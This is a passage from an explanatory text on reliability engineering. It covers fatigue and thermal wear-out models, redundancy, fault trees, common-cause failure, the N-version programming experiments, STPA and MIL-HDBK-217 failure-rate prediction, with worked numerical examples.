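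That shape is often wrong, because factories make mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of the brackets have a bad weld and an average strength of only 380 newtons, with the usual standard deviation of 40. For these β is 30/50, or 0.6, and the failure probability is 0.274. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.00135 + 0.01 × 0.274 = 0.0041

The defective 1 per cent triple the failure probability and account for two thirds of the failures. They are also hard to detect, because a sample of 50 brackets has a 60 per cent chance of containing none. Even a very large sample would have an average strength of 499 newtons and a standard deviation of 42, nearly the same as before. An engineer who put these correct values into the normal formula would get a failure probability of 0.0019, less than half the true figure. Knowing that a welding machine sometimes misfires is more useful for estimating a rare failure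 than knowing the average strength more precisely.

The formula covers one emergency stop, but the lorry will make many. The same bracket faces every stop, and one that has survived several is probably strong. For the sound brackets, the chance of a break in 100 stops is about 0.04. It would be 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^100, or about 0.13, if strength and load were both drawn afresh at each stop. Without damage, the risk per stop falls as the weak brackets drop out. For the risk to rise with age, either the loads must grow or the brackets must weaken. If damage reduces the brackets' average strength to 450 newtons, the chance of failure in a single stop rises to 0.023, about 17 times the original figure.

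### Miner's rule for fatigue

The National Research Council calls a failure caused by a single excessive load an overstress failure, and one caused by the cumulative effect of many loads a wear-out failure. In the *Mechanical Design Reliability Handbook*, McLinn (2010) notes that most reliability examples use static models that often ignore cumulative fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads too small to break the part at once.

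Engineers measure fatigue by loading specimens repeatedly at a fixed stress and counting the cycles until they break. Miner's rule extends these results to a mixture of stresses. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress and N₂ at another, each cycle uses up 1/N₁ or 1/N₂ of its life. After n₁ cycles at the first stress, n₂ at the second and so on, the damage is

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

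Suppose the toolbox bracket would survive 3.2 million ordinary bumps of 100 newtons or 100,000 potholes of 200 newtons. Each year the lorry hits 160,000 bumps and 3,000 potholes. The yearly damage is 160,000/3,200,000 + 3,000/100,000 = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The predicted life is therefore 12.5 years. Potholes make up less than 2 per cent of the cycles but cause more than a third of the damage. With the same number of bumps, the bracket would last 6.7 years if the lorry hit 10,000 potholes a year and 16.7 years if it hit 1,000.

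In this example, doubling the force divides the number of cycles by 32, so life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the force. A driver who carries enough extra tools to raise every force by 10 per cent shortens the bracket's life by 38 per cent. Small differences in load can therefore produce large differences in lifetime, even among identical brackets.

Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, which matters in real materials. A few heavy loads can start a crack that later grows under loads too light to have started it. In some metals, a single heavy load can also squeeze the material at the tip of an existing crack and slow its growth. Test specimens often break when D is well below or well above 1, and even nominally identical specimens at a constant stress break after different numbers of cycles. When loads are irregular, the engineer also has to convert the record of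 forces into countable cycles before applying the rule. The rule is still useful for comparing designs and routes, but a designer who needs the bracket to last 12.5 years should not plan to reach a D of 1 in that time.

### The Arrhenius relation for heat

Heat causes damage without any movement, by speeding up chemical reactions and the diffusion of atoms. The Arrhenius relation describes the rate of such a process:

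rate = A exp(−E/(kT))

T is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The activation energy E is the energy barrier that atoms must cross, and A is a constant for the process. A higher barrier makes the process slower and more sensitive to temperature. Dividing the rate at T₂ by the rate at T₁ removes A and gives the acceleration factor:

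AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Suppose corrosion with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts destroys a chip after ten years at 55°C. At 85°C the corrosion would run about 8 times as fast, so the chip would last about 15 months. Between 55°C and 65°C the rate roughly doubles, which agrees with the common rule of thumb that every ten-degree rise halves the life. But that rule depends on the activation energy. Going from 55°C to 85°C would speed up the corrosion by a factor of only 4.4 if the activation energy were 0.5 electronvolts, and by about 14 if it were 0.9.

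The relation also applies to only one process at a time. Suppose two processes contribute equally to the failure rate at 55°C, one with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts and the other with 1.0. At 85°C the total rate is about 11 times as high, mostly because of the second process. An engineer who fits a single Arrhenius curve to the rates at these two temperatures and extends it to 25°C will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than three, because the process with the lower activation energy causes most failures at that temperature. The same error can affect accelerated testing, in which engineers raise the stress to make products fail sooner.

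Temperature changes can also damage a device, because its materials expand and contract by different amounts and strain the joints between them. White and Bernstein (2008) note in the NASA handbook *Microelectronics Reliability* that electronics with adequate margins against extreme temperatures are often more sensitive to this cycling than to steady heat. An Arrhenius curve for steady temperature does not account for cycling. IEEE's *Physics Of Failure* gives the Coffin-Manson model, which relates life to the size of the strain in each cycle. It applies to low-cycle fatigue, in which each cycle strains the material enough to break it after relatively few repetitions.

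### The five steps of a physics-of-failure analysis

Physics of failure uses models like these to estimate the life of a whole product or part from what will destroy it. Lecture slides in IMS Bordeaux's *Micro and Nano- Electronics Reliability* (2021) set out a procedure that amounts to five steps:

1. Describe the product and the conditions of use, drawing on field records of similar products.
2. Test samples under increased stress, both to find the level that breaks them at once and to see how they wear out.
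3. Examine the failed samples, identify the failure modes and mechanisms, and estimate the constants in a model of each mechanism.
4. Calculate or measure the stresses in the test and in normal use.
5. Put the stresses of normal use into the models to estimate the product's life.

For the kettle switch, the first step gives a current of 13 amperes and four boils a day in a household. Suppose testing and examination show that arcing welds the contacts after 20,000 openings at 10 amperes, and that life is inversely proportional to the square of the current. At 13 amperes the contacts should last 20,000/1.3², or about 11,800 openings. That is 8.1 years in the household, or about 590 days in an office that boils water twenty times a day.

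The slides also describe a vibration experiment that Berthou and colleagues published in 2010. They shook ten circuit boards carrying large chip packages, at four levels of vibration, until a connection broke. Without glue, the boards failed in a copper track beneath one of the solder balls that attach the package. Glued packages lasted longer. Unglued boards at one level of vibration and glued boards at three and a half times that level had about the same calculated stress in the copper, and they lasted about equally long. This is decent evidence that stress at the failure site determines how long a board lasts, although ten boards are too few to tell us much about variation in lifetime.

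### Margins, derating and screening

A designer who knows the mechanism can also delay the failure by derating, which means using a part below its rated stress. The National Research Council points out that a part generally has no sharp limit of load, current or temperature below which it lasts forever and above which it fails immediately. Staying further below the rating therefore usually extends the part's life. If the kettle's designer uses a switch that lasts 20,000 openings at 16 amperes, and the same square law holds, it should last about 30,000 openings at 13 amperes, or four years in the office.

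The lorry owner can derate the brackets by using a lighter toolbox. Reducing the average jolt from 350 to 300 newtons lowers the probability that a sound bracket fails in one stop from 0.00135 to 0.00003. If 1 per cent of brackets are defective, the overall failure probability falls from 0.0041 to about 0.0006, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the defective brackets.

Screening removes weak parts before customers receive them. In *Reliability Design Handbook*, Anderson (1976) lists poor welds, bad solder joints, contamination and cracked insulation among the causes of early failure, and argues that better control of manufacturing can prevent many of them. Suppose the bracket factory instead pulls every bracket with a force of 400 newtons and sells those that hold. Out of 10,000 brackets, the test would break about 69 of the 100 defective ones and 61 of the 9,900 sound ones.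 If the pull doesn't damage the remaining brackets, their failure probability would be about 0.0006, the same as with the lighter toolbox.

Knowing the failure mechanism helps the factory choose the right screening test. Pulling on the brackets finds weak welds, but running the kettles hot for a day may miss a contact that will fail only after thousands of arcs. White and Bernstein criticize the military prediction handbook for encouraging screening without considering which failure mechanisms a test would expose.

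Better models can also lead designers to use smaller margins. According to White and Bernstein, chips once lasted for decades, far longer than anyone needed. Manufacturers now understand wear-out well enough to design chips to last three to seven years, which is what most customers want. Makers of aircraft and medical equipment need longer lives but often have to buy the same chips.

### What the physics leaves uncertain

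Even a correct model requires information about how people will use the product. The kettle switch would last about 16 years at two boils a day, but a little over three years at ten. The National Research Council gives the example of home computers, some of which run all day beside a sunny window while others sit near an air conditioner and are off at night. It concludes that no precise description of a system's operating environment exists, though sensors in newer products are reducing the problem. Engineers can collect sensor records and represent use by a probability distribution, as they do for load and strength. The model then converts this into a distribution of lifetimes, which may still be very wide.

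Combining mechanisms is harder, because an engineer can multiply their survival probabilities only if the mechanisms are independent, and often they are not. Temperature cycles, for example, can open cracks that let in moisture, which speeds up corrosion. Removing one mechanism can also expose another, as it did in the vibration experiment, where gluing the packages made the small components around them the weakest parts. White and Bernstein expect this to be common in modern chips, because designers have already suppressed the mechanisms that used to dominate. They criticize commercial methods for relying on the acceleration of a single dominant mechanism.

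*Physics of Failure as an Integrated Part of Design for Reliability* (2005) reviewed several case studies and judged the physics-of-failure method essential for design. It also found that the method is hard to apply to full systems, estimates failure rates before wear-out poorly, and needs a validated model of every potential failure mechanism. The National Research Council is more optimistic and considers such models as effective for new materials and structures as for existing ones. That can be true only of mechanisms engineers already know, and a new material may fail in a way nobody has seen.

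The slides from IMS Bordeaux likewise apply physics of failure only to wear-out, not to the random failures of a product's middle years. Those failures also have physical causes, such as a power surge or a kettle dropped in the sink. An engineer can model what a given surge does to a chip, but needs records of surges to estimate how many chips will be exposed to one.

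## From parts to systems: redundancy, shared causes and interactions

A product's chance of failure depends on how likely each part is to fail, which combinations of failed parts stop the product, and how often those parts fail together. A power surge, for example, can destroy several chips on the same circuit at once. The standard formulas account for the combinations, but they assume that parts fail independently and that a product fails only because some of its parts have failed.

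### Series systems and Lusser's law

Reliability engineers call a system a series system if it stops working when any one of its parts fails, whether or not the parts sit in a row. A kettle is one, because it is useless without its heating element, its switch or its plug. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work is the product of their separate chances:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

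For Robert Lusser's 100 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, the system's reliability is 0.99^100, or 0.37. If a chain were as strong as its weakest link, as the saying goes, the reliability would be 0.99. Many engineers call the formula Lusser's law, although the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces it to a theory of Eric Pieruschka's that the developers of the V-1 missile used. With 400 such parts, the reliability falls to 0.018. For a system of 100 parts to reach 0.99, each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999, so it must fail about a hundredth as often.

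The hazard rates of the parts add, just as the hazard rates of separate causes of failure add within a single unit. A system of a hundred parts, each with a constant failure rate and an MTBF of one million hours, therefore has an MTBF of 10,000 hours.

Parts that tend to fail together make a series system more reliable than the formula predicts. If all 100 parts either fail together or survive together, the system's reliability is 0.99. Assuming that parts fail independently therefore usually underestimates the reliability of a series system, though it usually overestimates the reliability of a system with backups.

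### Backups and voting

A parallel system fails only when all its units fail, so if the units fail independently, the system's failure probability is the product of theirs. The Department of Defense gives the example of five parallel units, each with a reliability of 0.99. The probability that all five fail is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

Many systems need some of their units but not all. If a system has n identical units, each with reliability R, and needs at least k of them, its reliability is

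Σ C(n, i) R^i (1 − R)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Setting k to n gives the series formula, and setting it to 1 gives the parallel one. Suppose an air traffic centre has four displays with a reliability of 0.9 each and needs three. All four work with a probability of 0.9^4, or 0.6561, and exactly three with a probability of 4 × 0.9^3 × 0.1, or 0.2916, so the centre's reliability is 0.9477.

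A common arrangement has three units and accepts any answer that two of them share. The formula then reduces to 3R² − 2R³. If R is 0.9, voting raises the reliability to 0.972. If R is 0.5, it makes no difference, and if R is 0.4, it lowers the reliability to 0.352, because at least two of the three units usually fail.

Voting also suits short missions better than long ones. Take units with a constant failure rate and a mean life of 1,000 hours. A single unit fails on about one ten-hour flight in 100, and a voting trio on about three in 10,000. But the trio's mean life is only 833 hours, because the first failure comes after 333 hours on average and the second, which disables the trio, comes 500 hours later. Operators keep the short-flight benefit by replacing failed units between flights.

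The choice of k also affects false alarms. Suppose each channel in a reactor's shutdown system misses one real emergency in 1,000 and gives a false alarm once in ten years. If either of two channels can stop the reactor, the pair misses one emergency in a million but causes a needless shutdown every five years. If both must signal an alarm to stop it, needless shutdowns become very rare, but the pair misses almost two emergencies in 1,000. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote miss about three in a million, and a single false alarm does not stop the reactor.

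### Fault trees

Real systems mix these arrangements, and engineers use fault trees to keep track of them. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of a page and works downwards through the events that could cause it. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any of them does. If the events below are independent, the probability of the event above an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. For an OR gate, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to the sum of the probabilities if they are small.

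Suppose a basement has two electric pumps, either of which can keep it dry in a storm. In any storm, each pump has a 0.02 chance of being broken, and the mains power has a 0.001 chance of failing. The top event, a flooded basement, requires both pumps to stop, so an AND gate joins two branches, one for each pump. Each branch has an OR gate, because a pump stops if it is broken or has no power.

Calculating each branch separately gives about 0.021, and multiplying the two gives 0.00044. That result is wrong because the same power failure appears in both branches. The analyst has to find the smallest sets of events that can cause the flood, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here they are the power failure alone and the breakdown of both pumps. The probability is therefore about 0.001 + 0.02², or 0.0014, more than three times the first result.

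The cut sets also help the owner decide what to buy. A third pump lowers the probability of a flood from 0.0014 to 0.0010. A backup battery for one of the existing pumps lowers it to 0.0005, even if the battery works only nine times out of ten.

### Common-cause failure

The shared power supply is easy to see on the basement's wiring diagram, but other shared causes are harder to find. The same silt may block both pumps, or the same electrician may have wired both incorrectly. When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and left only one of its emergency diesel generators working.

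Suppose two safety channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they should fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The proportion of failures that come from shared causes is the beta factor, β, which Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, introduced in the 1970s. If q is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is

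βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each component fails on 0.1% of demands (q = 0.001) and 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables both components (β = 0.05), shared causes account for 50 failures of the pair per million demands and coincident independent failures account for 0.9. The pair therefore fails about 51 times per million demands, compared with once if all failures were independent.

Adding a third channel reduces the figure only from 51 to 50, because it prevents almost no failures except those in which both channels happen to fail independently at the same time. Halving each channel's failure probability, with the same beta factor, gives about 25. Reducing the beta factor to 1 per cent instead gives about 11. Designers can reduce the beta factor by putting the channels in separate rooms with separate power supplies, buying them from different manufacturers, and having different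 technicians service them on different days.

A Department of Defense handbook says that the independence of failures is "usually the case for most practical purposes". It says this about series systems, where assuming independence does little harm, but it then makes the same assumption when it multiplies the failure probabilities of parallel units. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the five parallel units in its example would fail together about once in 2,000 times, which is five million times as often as the handbook calculates.

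The beta factor is hard to measure. If a plant tested two such channels every month, the average wait for them to fail together would be more than 1,600 years. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants, whose equipment and maintenance may differ from those of the plant they are studying. In the formula, a shared cause always disables every channel. In more detailed models, a cause can disable two channels out of four, for example, but these models have more parameters to estimate from the same few events.

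### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Backups protect least against design faults. If two computers run the same program on the same input, both make the same mistake. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that such failures still have a probability, because nobody can predict when an input that makes the program fail will arrive. Even identical copies can help, though. They mention that in fault-tolerant systems made by the computer company Tandem, a second copy of the software survived 82 per cent of the software failures, because the two copies ran slightly out of step and many faults cause trouble only when a machine is in an unusual state.

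The usual remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. Supporters of this method, N-version programming, expected programs written independently to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that expectation.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson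 then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 results differed or the program crashed.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of the inputs. The average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If these two had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

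Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The specification told students to compare angles, but four of them compared the cosines instead, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them, measured between the other two, is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the shared mistakes.

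Knight and Leveson acknowledged their experiment's limits. The programmers were students, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and all of them performed the same task. They concluded only that engineers could not calculate the benefit of voting by assuming independence, not that voting was useless.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process. They argued that better development rules would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

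In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles team had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Two different faults can also defeat a vote if they cause failures on the same input. They added that the team's 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programmers had little room to differ. NASA later led a larger study with 20 versions, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group that analysed it included one of their critics and also rejected independence. Their reply is partisan, but a claim that programs fail independently needs a statistical test, and Knight and Leveson had run one.

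### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they face the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a formula. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might take on the task whose programs would fail on input x. If two of them work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use, the chance that both fail is

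E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard and one program in ten fails on it, while no program fails on the other inputs. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 100 in a million (0.01 × 0.1²). If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, which raises the chance that the second fails from 0.001 to 0.1.

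In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of programmers write a program that fails. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that failure rate takes seventeen programs. On any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to fail.

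### The case for different designs

Littlewood and colleagues accept that programs do not fail independently but still defend using programs with different designs. They point out that in Knight and Leveson's results, the average system with a two-out-of-three vote was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, which people often forget. Knight and Leveson's later reply gives failure rates of 0.00004 for three-program systems and 0.0007 for single programs, an improvement of about seventeen times. Voting therefore gave a large benefit, but the failure rate was still some forty times the roughly one in a million that independence would have predicted.

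These are averages, and the one system a customer buys may be better or worse. Some of the voting systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. However, nobody knows in advance which program will be good, and Littlewood and colleagues regard a second design partly as insurance against an unusually bad first one.

Companies can also try to make the designs differ, for instance by requiring different programming languages or testing methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the chance that a program written under A and one written under B both fail on a randomly chosen input is E[θ_A]E[θ_B] plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which measures whether inputs that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B. If A's hard inputs tend to be easy under B, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence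 predicts. But nobody can measure the difficulty functions for a new project without commissioning many programs to do the same job.

It is therefore much easier to argue that a second design helps than to say how much. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Testing improves each program but may also make the programs more alike, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

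Airbus used different programs in the flight controls of its A320, although the plane's certification did not depend on them. But Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with different programs, but they considered this weak evidence for the approach because well-made single programs might have done as well.

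The other long-standing objection to N-version programming was its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. The lower cost does not reduce the errors that versions share.

If two programs tend to fail on the same inputs, engineers may be able to give them different ones. One channel might stop a reactor when the temperature is too high and another when the pressure is too high, or an aircraft might measure its height with instruments that rely on different physical principles. A situation that is difficult for one channel may then be routine for the other. Both can still fail if the engineers who wrote their requirements overlooked the same danger.

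### Reliable parts, unsafe system

Knight and Leveson looked for programs that gave wrong answers. Nancy Leveson later argued, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that many accidents happen even though every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent in December 1999.

The lander was to unfold its legs about 1,500 metres above the ground, descend on its engines and shut them down when sensors in the legs detected the surface. Tests showed that the jolt of unfolding could make the sensors briefly signal a touchdown. The engineers knew about such signals, but the software requirements did not describe them. The program would have stored the false signal and shut down the engines at 40 metres, when it began to act on touchdown data. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The investigators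 considered this the most probable cause of the loss, but could not prove it because the lander sent no data during its descent.

No component had broken. The sensors reacted to movement as sensors of that type normally do, and the program met its written requirements. Neither more reliable copies of these parts nor a second computer running the same program would have prevented the loss. Leveson calls such losses component interaction accidents and argues that they become more common as software connects more parts of a system.

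The lander's intended function was to land, so its loss was a reliability failure of the whole lander by the ordinary definition. Calculations that begin with the failure rates of parts would still not have revealed the danger. An analyst could have included the false signal in a fault tree, with a probability close to 1, but only after realising that it mattered.

Another of Leveson's cases, from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, shows more clearly that safety and reliability are different. A chemical reactor's computer was programmed to hold every control steady and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer followed its specification, as it would have every time, and held the flow where it was. The reactor overheated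 and discharged its contents into the air.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red, so the trains are delayed but don't collide. An aircraft can't stop safely in flight, so its safety depends much more on its reliability.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

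Leveson developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find dangers that don't begin with a broken part. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the lander's engines, these would be:

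- nobody gives a necessary command: the engines keep running after touchdown and tip the lander over;
- a command comes when it does harm: the engines shut down while the lander is still in the air;
- a command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: the engines start before the lander has separated from its parachute;
- an action stops too soon or continues too long: the engines brake for too short a time and the lander arrives too fast.

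Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. For the engines shutting down in the air, they would ask what could make the program register a landing that had not happened. A false sensor signal is an obvious candidate. The remedy is to require the program to discard any touchdown signal from before the final descent, which takes very little code.

The more familiar failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from how each part can fail. An engineer using it might have listed a faulty leg sensor, but the real sensor was working. STPA starts from the command, which makes analysts more likely to ask about misleading signals from working parts. It still depends on what they know, and a team that has never heard of the jolt from the legs may not think of it. STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson regards this as an advantage because she considers most figures for software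 and design errors misleading, but engineers must then use their judgement to choose which of many scenarios to deal with first.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about what any analysis could achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one disturbance quickly causes the next. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979. A light in the control room went out when the plant's controls sent the valve the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators believed it had closed, misread the state of the reactor and reduced its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but nobody had foreseen the combination, and the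 operators had little time to work it out. Perrow added that backups and safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. On American aircraft carriers they found crews who trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked each other's work. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. The Berkeley group concluded that people can manage complex and tightly coupled systems well. But they had chosen organisations with good records, and a good record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history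 of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent record and thought they supported Perrow.

Probabilistic risk analysts, who combine fault trees with estimates of how accidents develop, replied that their method can find combinations of small faults. Their main evidence is the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It concluded in 1975 that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak through a valve, and human error made it serious. But a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis had found in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its figures.

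George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who defended the method in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), conceded that it deals poorly with software failures, design errors and organisational culture. He argued that its results should inform decisions but not determine them. This claim is more modest than those of the early studies and easier to defend against Perrow's criticism. Perrow may be right that no analyst can foresee every combination of failures, but a plant owner cannot use his theory to judge whether to expect an accident in ten years or ten thousand, or whether to buy a third pump or a battery. A fault tree can at least help with the choice of equipment, provided that someone can supply a failure probability for each part.

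## Predicting failure rates from the parts list

For electronic parts, engineers usually take those figures from a handbook. The best known is MIL-HDBK-217, whose latest version is the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995). With this handbook and a parts list, an engineer can calculate an MTBF for a radio before it is built.

### Base rates and multipliers

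The calculation starts with a base failure rate for each part, λb, and multiplies it by factors for the conditions in which the part will work. For one common kind of transistor, the failure rate per million hours is

λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where the factors stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. The rates and factors come from statistical fits to past failures in the field and in tests. The records were so scarce that the analysts could not afford to discard incomplete ones. According to Peter and colleagues, they could put records that lacked a piece of information, such as the temperature, in a category called "missing" and give it a factor of its own.

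One of the handbook's shortest models covers surface acoustic wave filters, which radios use to select a band of frequencies. It has no temperature or stress factor:

λp = 2.1 × πQ × πE

The quality factor is 1 for a filter made to good commercial standards. It is 0.1 if the filter has also been screened with ten temperature cycles between −55°C and 125°C, with electrical tests at the extremes. The environment factor is 0.5 in an air-conditioned room or in orbit, 4 in a vehicle, 8 in a helicopter and 220 in a shell fired from a cannon. An ordinary filter in a vehicle therefore has a predicted rate of 2.1 × 1 × 4, or 8.4 failures per million hours, and a screened one has a rate of 0.84.

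Chips have a slightly different formula, (C1πT + C2πE)πQπL, in which C1 depends on the complexity of the circuit, C2 on its package and πL on how mature its production is. For a 16-bit microprocessor of the common MOS type, C1 is 0.28. If πT is 0.5, C2 is 0.02, πE is 4, and πQ and πL are both 1, the predicted rate is 0.14 + 0.08, or 0.22 failures per million hours.

To get the rate for a whole radio, the engineer adds up the rates of its parts, including the circuit boards and connectors. If a vehicle radio has two ordinary filters, this processor and other parts that add 3 failures per million hours, the total is 16.8 + 0.22 + 3, or about 20 failures per million hours. The predicted MTBF is the inverse, about 50,000 hours. With screened filters, the total falls to 4.9 and the MTBF rises to about 204,000 hours. This one factor quadruples the predicted MTBF, whether or not the temperature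 cycles would have found any weak filters.

Adding the rates treats the radio as a series system of independent parts with constant failure rates. As an exception, the handbook allows the failure rate of motors to rise with age. It assumes that the wires between connectors never fail. For early bids, it also has a simpler method, the parts count, which needs little more than the environment and the number and quality of the parts. This method usually predicts more failures than the detailed one.

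### Why buyers wanted a number in advance

A buyer choosing between two radios that haven't been built yet can't test either of them. If each supplier predicts reliability from its own records, the buyer can't tell whether a better prediction reflects a better radio or a more optimistic supplier. According to an article in Electronics Cooling, a trade magazine, US procurement agencies wanted every supplier to use the same method for this reason. They cared more about uniformity than accuracy. The 1965 edition of the handbook gave every integrated circuit the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, regardless of its maker, design or use. A supplier could therefore lower its predicted failure rate by using fewer chips but not by using better ones.

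Once contracts cited the handbook, suppliers had little freedom to use other failure-rate data, and other sources gradually disappeared. The method spread beyond the military during the 1980s, when the car and telephone industries adapted it for their own products.

*Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) reports that space contracts still often specify a single probability that a satellite will be working at the end of its design life. Suppliers commonly use the handbook to show compliance. Suppose a contract requires one electronic unit to have a reliability of 0.95 over five years, or about 43,800 hours. If the unit's failure rate is constant, it can be at most −ln(0.95)/43,800 per hour, or 1.17 failures per million hours. One ordinary filter in orbit, with a predicted rate of 1.05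 failures per million hours, uses most of that allowance, while a screened one uses less than a tenth of it.

A requirement like this rewards suppliers for improving the prediction, even if they don't improve the product. The Department of Defense warns in the handbook that people who see the prediction only as a number to exceed can usually exceed it without affecting the system. The handbook's checklist for reviewers mentions predictions that omit parts or assume optimistic quality levels or favourable environments.

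A 1994 reform of US military standards singled out the handbook as a barrier to commercial practices and a major source of cost. In February 1995 a defence official ordered the words "do not cite this document as a requirement" printed on its cover in large capitals. According to the foreword, a contractor does not have to comply with the handbook even if a contract cites it. General Motors banned the method in 1996, and a 2011 US Army regulation forbids its use in requests for bids.

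### Nine army radios

In 1987 the US Army tested radios from nine suppliers for SINCGARS, its programme for a new combat radio. Peter and colleagues reproduce the results, which Cushing and others published in 1993. The last column here is the predicted MTBF divided by the observed MTBF.

| Supplier | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
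| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six of the nine predicted MTBFs were too high, and only two came within 20 per cent of the measured value. The predictions also greatly understated how much the radios differed in reliability. The highest predicted MTBF was about four times the lowest, but the highest measured MTBF was 135 times the lowest.

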